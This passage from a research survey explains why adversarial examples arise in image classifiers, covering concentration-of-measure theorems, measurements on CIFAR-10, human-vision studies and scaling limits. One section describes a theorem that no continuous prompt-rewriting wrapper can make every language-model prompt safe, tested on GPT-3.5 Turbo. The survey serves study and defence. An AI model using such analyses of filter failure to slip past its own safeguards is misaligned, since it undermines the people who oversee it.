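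The defender cannot do better with any other shape. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which mathematicians proved in the 1970s: among all sets of probability *p*, the one that grows least when expanded by *r* is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. Every classifier with error rate *p* therefore satisfies

$$\Pr[E_r]\;\ge\;\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+r\big),$$

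where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *t*.

The dimension *d* does not appear in this formula, but it determines how small a change of 4.65 is relative to the input. The square of an input's length is a sum of *d* terms that average 1, so a typical input has length about √*d*. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A typical Gaussian input of that size has length 55, and 4.65 is about 8% of that. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length is 388 and 4.65 is 1.2% of it. Two random inputs of the larger size are about 549 apart, yet 99% of inputs are within 4.65 of an error.

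Reducing the error rate moves the errors away very slowly:

| Error rate | Half of inputs have an error within | 99% of inputs have an error within | The 99% distance as a share of typical length, *d* = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 4.65 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 6.05 | 1.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 7.08 | 1.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00 | 8.32 | 2.1% |

At this dimension, protecting even half of the inputs against changes of 10% of their typical length would require a classifier with an error rate below 10⁻³²⁸, which in practice means one that makes no errors.

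The result concerns ℓ2 distance. In the half-space example, the attacker puts the whole change into one coordinate, which may move by 4.65 standard deviations. This change is small compared with the input's ℓ2 norm but large for a single pixel, so the argument does not guarantee changes that are small in ℓ∞.

### Wrong answers and changed answers

In the Gaussian argument, an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong at the changed input, which is the definition Diochnos and his co-authors prefer. A perfect classifier makes no errors for an attack to reach, so the theorem does not apply to it. Other theorems require only that the prediction change, so they need no initial error, but their conclusion is weaker.

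For example, let the true label of a Gaussian input be A if $x_1$ is positive and B otherwise, and take a classifier that is always right. Since $x_1$ lies between −2.33 and 2.33 for 98% of inputs, an attacker can change the prediction on those inputs by moving each one at most about 2.33. Each move also crosses the true boundary, so the classifier is right before and after. No classifier that divides the inputs equally between two labels can have more stable predictions than this. The classes in this task lie close together, and a defender would want the prediction to change when an input crosses the boundary between them.

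### Two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the link between error and vulnerability on a task with a known perfect solution. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere the point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the centre always gives the right answer.

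They proved that if a classifier errs on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where *n* is the dimension. This is the Gaussian result on a smaller scale, because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. With an error rate of 1%, the limit is 0.10.

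Gilmer and his co-authors then trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million test points. They searched for errors by starting at a random point and moving along the sphere in the direction that most increased the network's loss. Every point along the way truly belonged to the same class. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The theorem implies that the average distance is at most 0.23 for an error rate of 1 in 10 million.

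They repeated the measurement on 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. As long as a network still made enough errors to count, the distance to the nearest error was always close to the theoretical maximum. The networks were therefore vulnerable because they made errors at all, not because training had arranged the errors badly.

On this task, however, a network can reach zero error. One of the three designs computes a weighted sum of squares, and it makes no errors if all 500 of its effective weights lie between 0.59 and 1. When trained on unlimited fresh examples, the network had every weight in that range and no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million examples, more than 300 weights fell outside the range, although the network again made no mistakes on 20 million test points. The errors from these weights cancel out on a typical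 input, but an attacker looks for the rare inputs on which they don't.

A different method makes almost no errors with a modest amount of data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses the fact that random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius *r* are almost all about *r*√2 apart. Two points on the inner sphere are therefore about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere 1.84, and one on each 1.64. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, fails here because outer points are closer to inner points than to each other. But the pattern of distances identifies each sphere, and the method's error rate falls exponentially with the dimension, fast enough that the distance to the nearest error does not shrink.

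A designer can also build the solution into the model. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that if an idealised model's answer does not change when the input rotates about the centre, one example from each sphere in effect covers every point on both. For photographs, nobody knows a comparably complete list of the changes that should not affect the answer.

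### From spheres to any concentrated space

The isoperimetric inequality identifies the best possible shape for the set of errors, but mathematicians know that shape for only a few spaces. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that a cruder property, concentration, is enough. For any space with a distance and a probability distribution, let α(*b*) be the largest share of points that can lie farther than *b* from a set containing at least half the probability. The space is concentrated if α(*b*) falls quickly as *b* grows.

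If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(*b*), more than half of all inputs lie within *b* of an error. An input is "safe" if it is farther than *b* from every error, so every error is farther than *b* from every safe input. If safe inputs made up at least half the probability, then by the definition of α, the points farther than *b* from all of them would have probability at most α(*b*). These points include all the errors, whose probability exceeds α(*b*), so safe inputs must make up less than half.

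Over half of inputs now lie within *b* of an error, so the definition applies again to this set. All but a share α(*b*′) of inputs therefore lie within *b* + *b*′ of an error. For Gaussian data α(2.33) is 1%, so the distance is 2.33 after the first step and 4.65 after both, the same numbers as before.

The theorem covers Gaussian data, spheres, cubes, balls and random permutations. It also covers any list of independent features when distance is the number of features changed. Suppose a malware detector receives 10,000 independent features and errs on 1% of programs. The inequality for such lists then implies that an attacker can make it err on 99% of programs by changing at most 304 features in each, about 3% of the total. The features of real programs are far from independent, though, and a changed list may not correspond to a program that runs. Mahloujifar and his co-authors left open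 whether images form a concentrated space.

In 2019 Elvis Dohmatob proved a related result that he called the "strong no free lunch" theorem. Unlike Wolpert's no free lunch theorem, it does not average over all possible labellings. It applies to one class at a time and assumes that the class's distribution satisfies a transport inequality. This means that probability has to move an average distance of at most σ√(2*K*) to turn the class distribution into another distribution *Q*. Here *K* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *Q* from the class distribution, a standard measure of how much the two differ, and σ describes the natural spread of the class.

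If the classifier gets a share *p* of the class wrong, concentrating the whole distribution on those errors gives *K* = ln(1/*p*). Let *q* be the share of inputs farther than *r* from every error. Concentrating the distribution on them gives *K* = ln(1/*q*). The distance between the two sets cannot exceed the sum of the two transport distances, so

$$r\le \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/q)} .$$

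With *p* = *q* = 1%, this gives *r* ≤ 6.07σ. The exact Gaussian figure is 4.65σ, so the more general assumption makes the bound about 30% looser.

The spread σ has to cover the direction in which the class varies most, and real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and his co-authors built an artificial set containing 1% of MNIST digits at one end of the widest direction, and its average distance from the other digits was 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. So no theorem that uses only the error rate can explain that network's vulnerability.

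### Images from a generator

A program might produce photographs from Gaussian numbers, even though photographs themselves are not Gaussian. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth function *g* turns a list of random Gaussian numbers *z* into an image. In the simplest case, changing *z* by a distance *r* changes the image by at most *Lr*, for some constant *L*. So if changing *z* by *r* is enough to change the classifier's prediction, then changing the image by at most *Lr* is also enough.

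Suppose a classifier assigns each of ten labels to a tenth of the generated images. By the Gaussian inequality, 99% of the lists *z* lie within 1.81 of a list whose image gets a different label, so 99% of images lie within 1.81*L* of an image with a different label. Any changed prediction counts as a success in this theorem, so it applies even to perfect classifiers. Fawzi and his co-authors also proved that, under their assumptions, some perturbations fool several classifiers at once if those classifiers have low error rates.

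Whether 1.81*L* is a small change depends on the generator. If *g* uses 100 random numbers, a typical *z* has length 10, and 1.81 is 18% of that. Changing *z* that much might turn one animal into another, which would make the new prediction correct.

An attacker can also leave the set of images that the generator produces. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) describe this as a serious weakness of trained networks in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. If the data lie on a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space, a classifier can be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and many directions lead off it. But Fawzi and colleagues showed that a defender can remove this weakness by accepting half the robustness. If a classifier's predictions withstand changes of size *r* between generated images, the defender can build another classifier that withstands arbitrary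 changes of size *r*/2.

The construction gives every input the label of the nearest generated image. Suppose an attacker moves a generated image by less than *r*/2. The generated image nearest to the altered image is also less than *r*/2 from the altered image, so it is less than *r* from the original and has the same label. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell likewise proved that nearest-neighbour classifiers are robust if the training examples cover the surface densely enough. Neither result guarantees that the nearest image can be found with little computation, and dense coverage may take an enormous number of examples.

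### Images as points in a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, assume no generator. An image with *n* values between 0 and 1 is a point in an *n*-dimensional cube, and each class has a probability density on that cube. Let *U* be the highest density that a class reaches, on a scale where an even spread over the whole cube has density 1. If the classifier gives the label of that class to at most half the cube, then a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance ε of an input with another label, with probability at least

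$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The original statement of the theorem has a misprint, so the exponent here comes from the corrected version in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026).

With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. A change of size 1 can move one value from its minimum to its maximum, while the diagonal of a cube with 3,072 dimensions is 55. A classifier that looked at only one value would be vulnerable to that change, and the theorem implies that more elaborate classifiers can do little better. In ℓ∞, a change of size 1 is the largest possible, so the theorem gives almost no guarantee for that distance.

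The assumption about *U* is very restrictive. Suppose that every value of a 3,072-dimensional image in some class stays within an interval covering 90% of its range. Then *U* is at least 0.9⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴¹, and the theorem guarantees nothing even for ε = 10, although the class may still be vulnerable.

Shafahi and his co-authors used the same framework to show that more pixels do not by themselves make images easier to attack. Replacing every pixel in the MNIST digits with a *b* × *b* block of identical pixels multiplies all distances between images by *b*. They proved that the change needed to fool every possible classifier also grows by a factor of *b*, so its relative size stays the same. Extra pixels can increase the limit on vulnerability only if they vary somewhat independently of the others.

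Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube photographs fill. They put a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and found that its volume shrank roughly as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. These numbers are approximate because the estimates relied on many altered copies of each image, but they are far from what the theorem requires. With λ = 0.80, it guarantees adversarial examples only if the attacker may make a root-mean-square change of about half the range of each value, which could be enough to replace the picture with another one.

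Goradel and colleagues also describe a contrasting theorem by Pal and co-authors, which gives conditions for a robust classifier to exist. At least one class must occupy an exponentially small volume, which seems to be true of photographs. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist, but nobody knows how to check this separation for real images.

Yet higher resolution helped attackers in practice. Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, some with defences, on versions of the same pictures at four resolutions. They measured the mean squared change per value that an attack needed to succeed 90% of the time. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for the most robust networks on food photographs, and by more than 20 on the task of identifying which AI system had made an image.

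The measured factors lie between two theoretical cases. If the extra pixels were only copies, the limit would not fall at all. If the total ℓ2 distance to an error stayed fixed, as for Gaussian data, the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39, because there are 39 times as many values. But the measured factors describe particular networks, and the number of training pictures stayed the same at every resolution, so poor learning could account for some of the fall. Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the design of the networks causes the fall.

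### The objection from human vision

People seem to be a counterexample to the claim that every classifier must have adversarial examples. They recognise most photographs correctly, and changing each pixel by one brightness level does not normally make them mistake a panda for a gibbon. The theorems cover every way of assigning labels, so if they applied to photographs with changes that small, they would apply to human vision too.

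One explanation is that photographs are not spread out enough for the theorems to apply at such small distances. In that case a machine could in principle be as robust as a person. Another is that people might make most of their errors on unusual pictures, such as badly blurred ones, far from the clear photographs on which researchers test robustness. The errors can be that far away only if the data vary much more in some directions than a uniform Gaussian does.

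The objection would fail if people had adversarial examples that nobody has found. The attack on the panda used the network's weights to calculate how to change every pixel, and no one can do this for a human brain. Random changes are a poor substitute, because the network with two hidden layers made no mistakes on 20 million random points, even though a directed search found errors near almost all of them. Human vision is therefore evidence, but not proof, that robust classification is possible.

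### Random networks

The theorems so far treat the data as random and allow any classifier. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) instead fixes the input and gives the network random weights, as it has before training, so it requires no assumption about how photographs are distributed. It studies convolutional networks, a common design for images, which apply the same weights at every position of the input. The sign of the network's output determines which of two classes an input belongs to.

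The proof rotates the input's channels, which are the *d* numbers at each position, using the same rotation at every position. Because the first layer's weights are equally likely to point in any direction, rotating the input has the same effect on the probabilities as drawing a new network. In the simplest case, negating the input also negates the output, so half of the rotated inputs give a positive output and half a negative one. The space of rotations in many dimensions is concentrated, so a small rotation is usually enough to flip the output's sign.

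With 1,000 channels, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that some change of at most 41% of the input's length flips the sign. For a typical input with at least 1,000 positions, the figure falls to about 1.3%. The bound depends more on the number of channels than on the number of pixels, and a colour photograph's three channels are too few to make it useful. Daniely extends the result to fixed-depth networks with ReLU units, the most common type, but not to trained networks. The result therefore shows that a network can start out vulnerable without having learned anything misleading from its data, but not whether training can remove the vulnerability.

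### A theorem about filters for language models

Not all the impossibility results depend on concentration. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, use topology, the study of properties such as continuity and connectedness, to examine defences for language models. Their subject is a wrapper, a program that rewrites a user's prompt before the model receives it. Each prompt has a harm score, and it counts as safe if the score is below some threshold. They proved that no wrapper can have all three of these properties:

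- It is continuous, so similar prompts have similar rewritten versions.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It turns every prompt into a safe one.

The theorem assumes that the space of prompts is connected (it has no gaps), that the score varies continuously, and that some prompts are safe and others unsafe. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged includes all the safe prompts and must contain its own edge. Because the space is connected, the safe region has edge points that are not themselves safe, and the wrapper must leave those unchanged too. Their scores equal the threshold exactly, so the wrapper fails to make them safe. Bhatt and colleagues checked the proofs by computer with the proof assistant Lean.

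A one-dimensional case shows how little this failure may matter. Let prompts be numbers from 0 to 1, let each number be its own harm score, and call a prompt safe if it is below 0.5. A continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But a wrapper that also replaces every number above 0.5 with 0.5 is continuous and never outputs a prompt scoring above 0.5. It violates the theorem's third condition only because a score of exactly 0.5 does not count as safe. If that score corresponds to a polite refusal, the failure is harmless, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

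Bhatt and colleagues also proved the stronger result that a whole region of prompts stays above the threshold if the harm score rises more steeply near the edge than the wrapper can bring it down. They tested this on a map of prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, on which 66 of 82 cells were unsafe. One simulated wrapper, which no one would choose as a defence, moved the cells smoothly, almost at right angles to the direction that would have reduced their scores. The theorem predicted that three particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. When the researchers instead let a discontinuous wrapper move each cell up to eight steps towards safety, no unsafe cells remained.

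Continuity is a poor assumption for text. "How do I kill a process?" and "How do I kill a person?" differ by one word, and a good filter should treat them very differently. Text also consists of separate symbols, so there is nothing halfway between one prompt and the next, and the space of actual prompts isn't connected in the usual sense. Bhatt and colleagues respond that one can always draw a continuous surface through the scores of any finite set of prompts. The theorem then applies to that surface, but the point at which the wrapper fails may lie between prompts, where there is no text for an attacker to send.

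They also proved a version for finite sets that does not assume continuity. It shows that a wrapper that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes all others safe must sometimes map two different prompts to the same one. A filter that replaces every dangerous request with one harmless sentence does this, and it loses only the wording of requests it was supposed to block. The practical difficulty is recognising which requests are dangerous. The theorem does not address this, because its conclusion holds even for a wrapper that knows every prompt's harm score in advance.

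## Measurements of how much robustness image data allow

Theorems based on concentration of measure rule out robust classifiers for photographs only if photographs are concentrated at the distances attackers use. Since 2019 researchers have estimated this concentration from standard image collections. The most common is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, horses and trucks. The usual attacker on CIFAR-10 may change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, or about 0.031.

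### Searching for the slowest-growing set of errors

Suppose a classifier errs on at least a share α of inputs. Its robust risk depends on where those errors lie, and the lowest possible value is

$$h(\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf_{E:\,\Pr[E]\ge\alpha}\Pr[E_\varepsilon],$$

where $E_\varepsilon$ contains every input within ε of the set *E*. For photographs, nobody knows the probability distribution, and nobody can try every possible set.

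Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, replaced the distribution with a sample of images and searched only among sets of simple shape. Without that restriction the search overfits, because an intricate enough set can contain 5% of the sample without being close to any of the other sampled images, yet be close to many new ones. They found a large gap of this kind between sampled and new images when they tried sets defined by a neural network. For ℓ∞ attacks they used the space outside *T* boxes, and proved that the best such set gives the true value of *h* in the limit as *T* grows, provided the sample has at least *T*⁴ images.

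The algorithm finds the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into *T* clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes counts as an error, so the errors lie where images are sparse. With 40 boxes on CIFAR-10, the error set contained 5.94% of the held-out images, and 18.13% of the held-out images lay within 8/255 of it, including those inside it.

A leading robust network of the time, by Madry and co-authors, misclassified 12.70% of CIFAR-10 images without an attack and 52.96% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues found a set with a comparable ordinary error rate and a robust risk of 29.21%. On the MNIST digits the gap was much smaller, 10.70% for the network against 8.28% for the set, so concentration could still have explained most of the failures there.

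A better choice of shape removed that possibility. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces, which are the best sets for Gaussian data. The ℓ∞ distance from an outside point *x* to the half-space where *w*·*x* + *b* ≤ 0 is simply

$$\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

so the computer can count exactly how many images an attacker could push into it. The search tries the directions in which the images vary most, along with modified versions of them. As a check, they ran it on 30,000 Gaussian points for which the true value of *h* was 84.13%, and it found 84.18%. The older method found no useful set at all on the same points.

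| Data and attack distance | Errors before → after attack, boxes (2019) | Errors before → after attack, half-spaces (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72% → 8.13% | 5.14% → 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

Average brightness helps show why a half-space can grow so slowly. An attacker who changes each value by at most 0.031 changes the average by at most 0.031. If the 3,072 values of an image were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.005, and the attacker could move almost any image into the darkest 5%. In photographs, many values rise and fall together, so averages vary much more, as between a night scene and a snow scene, and the same attacker can move far fewer images into the darkest 5%.

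A wider search could only find sets that grow more slowly, so apart from sampling error, 6.3% is an upper limit on the robust risk that concentration makes unavoidable for a classifier with a 5% ordinary error rate. Concentration therefore can't be why networks fail on a third or more of CIFAR-10 images under attack.

But the classifier behind the 6.3% is artificial. It is right everywhere outside the half-space and wrong everywhere inside it, so building it requires already knowing the true answers. Prescott and colleagues note that it may not be learnable.

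### Errors on ambiguous images

The search also ignores labels, so the best half-space might lie in the middle of a class, where an actual classifier is least likely to err. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, therefore required the errors to fall on images that people find ambiguous.

They used labels that many people had given to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. An image's uncertainty score is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If the official label is cat, and 60% of people chose cat and 30% chose dog, the score is 0.7. The average score was below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks misclassified.

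For a classifier with 8% ordinary errors, the highest robust accuracy the search found was about 90%. It fell to about 82% when the error set had to average at least 0.17. The best trained network with that error rate reached 66%. By these estimates, its 34 points of failure consist of 8 from ordinary error, 2 from concentration, 8 from ambiguity and 16 that none of these explains. A better search might find a value above 82%, so that figure is not a proven ceiling.

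Letting the classifier abstain on ambiguous images raises robust accuracy only a little. When another network abstained on the most ambiguous 2% of images, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%.

### What a robust classifier requires of the data

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They call a class "concentrated" if it puts most of its probability on a set of very small volume, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier sense of "concentration".

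Scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 in *n* dimensions, well away from the edge, and suppose some classifier has a robust risk of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of size ε. Then for at least one class there is a set *S* that contains all but δ of the class's probability and satisfies

$$\mathrm{Vol}(S)\le C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where *C* is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that label.

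The proof uses the fact that an input can withstand changes of size ε only if it lies at least ε from the boundary of its region. In many dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume is close to its surface. Removing a layer of thickness ε from the n-dimensional unit ball leaves a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, and by the Brunn–Minkowski inequality no other region inside the ball keeps a larger share. With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, nearly all of the class must fit into less than one part in 20 trillion of its region.

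Photographs plausibly meet this condition because their pixels depend strongly on one another. Random pixel values almost always produce static. If we divided the 3,072 values into neighbouring pairs and the two values in each pair always lay within 0.1 of each other, the images would occupy at most 0.19¹⁵³⁶ of the cube of possible images, or about 10⁻¹¹⁰⁸. Real photographs break this rule at the edges of objects, but the box volumes that Goradel and colleagues measured also shrank exponentially with the number of values.

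Small volume does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues proved that a classifier with robust risk of at most δ + γ exists if each class has its own set containing all but δ of its probability, and puts at most γ of its probability within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

Their example on a sphere shows why the earlier theorems do not apply to such data. One class lies around a point *P*, at distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, and the other is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat cut at distance 0.1 from *P* separates them. An attacker who can move inputs by 0.01 can push only the outer tenth of the first class across the cut and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second. The robust risk is therefore about 5% if the classes are equally common. The sphere is as concentrated as before, but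 half of the data is no longer spread evenly over it.

### The distance between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image collections. If any two images from different classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class classifies every image correctly, even after changes smaller than *r*. Fawzi and colleagues used the same argument for generated images.

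| Collection | Usual attack distance (ℓ∞) | Smallest gap between classes in the training set | Half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels, including three of SVHN's 73,257 images. Test images were slightly farther from training images of other classes than training images were.

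These gaps don't require images to differ much overall, since two images are at least 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ if a single value differs by that much. Two pictures of cats can be just as far apart as a cat and a dog. The nearest-class rule requires the distance to every possible cat, including those nobody has photographed. With a finite training set, a new cat may be closest to a dog. The measurements also come from samples, which may miss closer pairs that are rare.

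Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness do not inherently conflict on these data, but in practice there is still a trade-off between them. *VanillaBench* (2026) found that robust networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were 8.5 to 20 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same design. Part of the problem is poor generalisation. Networks trained with the robust methods that Yang and colleagues tested performed much better on their training images than on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to generalisation, and stresses the amount of training data.

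### Whether adversarial images fool people

People's ability to recognise photographs is the usual evidence that a robust classifier for them can exist, so it matters whether adversarial changes affect people too. Some early experiments instead tested whether people could guess a machine's mistakes, which is different from making the same mistakes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to a strange image, even one resembling television static. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement fell to near chance once they controlled which images and answer options people saw.

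In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, including Goodfellow and Papernot, tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people. In one experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the class the attack aimed at. Their error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than when the same perturbation was added upside down. The perturbations were large, changing pixel values by up to 32 steps.

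In three further experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants had unlimited time to compare two altered copies of one picture and say, for example, which of two altered vases looked more like a cat. Their choices matched the networks' ratings about 4 to 6 percentage points more often than chance, with changes of 2 to 16 steps. This shows that people are sensitive to the perturbations, but not that they would mistake the vase for a cat.

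Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that people's answers stayed stable under small image changes designed to fool ordinary networks, but changes of the same size designed to fool robust networks often altered what people saw and could steer them towards a chosen category. Human vision is therefore less robust than the usual argument assumes. However, if an altered picture really does look like a dog, answering "dog" is an error only if errors are defined by the original label.

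However, robust networks do not classify images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures. Two of the four robust ImageNet networks tested confidently disagreed about each picture, for example about whether it showed a lion or a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures made so that it would disagree with another network, each network matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of other participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

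The average agreement with people over the four networks had to be about 50%, because a person could agree with only one of the two networks that disagreed. The finding is that people did not consistently side with any one network. Seventeen other robust networks give a fairer comparison because they played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these 17 networks did not agree with people more often.

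These results are consistent with the networks' measured robustness, which concerns only small changes to natural photographs. The most robust of the four classified 62.3% of ImageNet test images correctly under attack at 4/255. But robust training does little to constrain how a network classifies images farther from the photographs, including many that people agree about.

### The limits of scale

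If the data allow robust classifiers, larger networks and more examples might eventually produce one. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far this could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on attacked versions of 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula whose simplest form is

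$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of images and *E* the loss that remains however large both become. Their full formula also accounts for the quality of the synthetic images.

A network trained with sizes chosen using the fitted formula set a record in 2024 of 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 93.68%. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time, while the record network took somewhat over 10²¹ operations. The prediction therefore extends the curve far beyond the data, and it is based on one family of network designs.

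To find out why the curve might level off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. They averaged about 64% correct, about 25 points lower than on the originals. They judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled class. In 39% of those invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within 8/255 that fooled another robust classifier fairly often changed what people saw.

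Bartoldson and colleagues put human accuracy at 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. They assumed that people would correctly classify every image the network classified correctly, so the figure is too high if people would get some of those images wrong. The attacks also targeted the network, and attacks aimed at people might do better, so the figure is not a limit on human robustness. A different network would have produced different images. The agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence.

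Leaving out the invalid images raises the record network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. Most of the gap between them remains, and more parameters alone may not close it. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales up networks whose robustness can be proved for individual images. Its larger networks became more accurate on unaltered images but less robust, until the researchers added synthetic training data.

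## Theorems on the cost of learning a robust classifier

Even if a robust classifier for photographs exists, as the measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest, someone still has to find it with limited examples, network size and computing time. Theorists have proved lower bounds on how much of each is needed, mostly for artificial tasks.

### Five possible worlds

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable. Later that year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, noticed a missing case, a robust classifier that exists but takes too long to run. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, described the resulting five cases as possible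 worlds:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but no feasible computation can run it.
3. A robust classifier exists and runs quickly, but learning it takes too many examples.
4. A moderate number of examples would identify a robust classifier, but no feasible computation can find it from them.
5. A feasible learning algorithm exists, though perhaps nobody has discovered it yet.

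The theorem of Fawzi and co-authors about images from a smooth generator describes tasks for which no robust classifier exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn doubted that classifying photographs is such a task, because people do it robustly with few errors. They suspected that the obstacle to learning a robust classifier for photographs was the computation needed for training.

The classification is coarse. "Feasible" means polynomial time, so an algorithm could count as feasible and still be far too slow in practice.

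### How many examples robustness takes

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares ordinary and robust learning on two classes of Gaussian data. Each input has *d* coordinates and a label of +1 or −1. The positive inputs form a round cloud centred on an unknown point θ at distance √*d* from the origin, and the negative inputs form an identical cloud centred on −θ. In each cloud, every coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

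One labelled example is enough for ordinary classification. The learner multiplies the example by its label to get a rough estimate *w* of θ, then classifies a new input *x* by the sign of *w*·*x*. Suppose *d* = 10,000, σ = 4, and the coordinates of θ come from a standard normal distribution. For positive inputs, *w*·*x* averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,650, so it is almost never negative.

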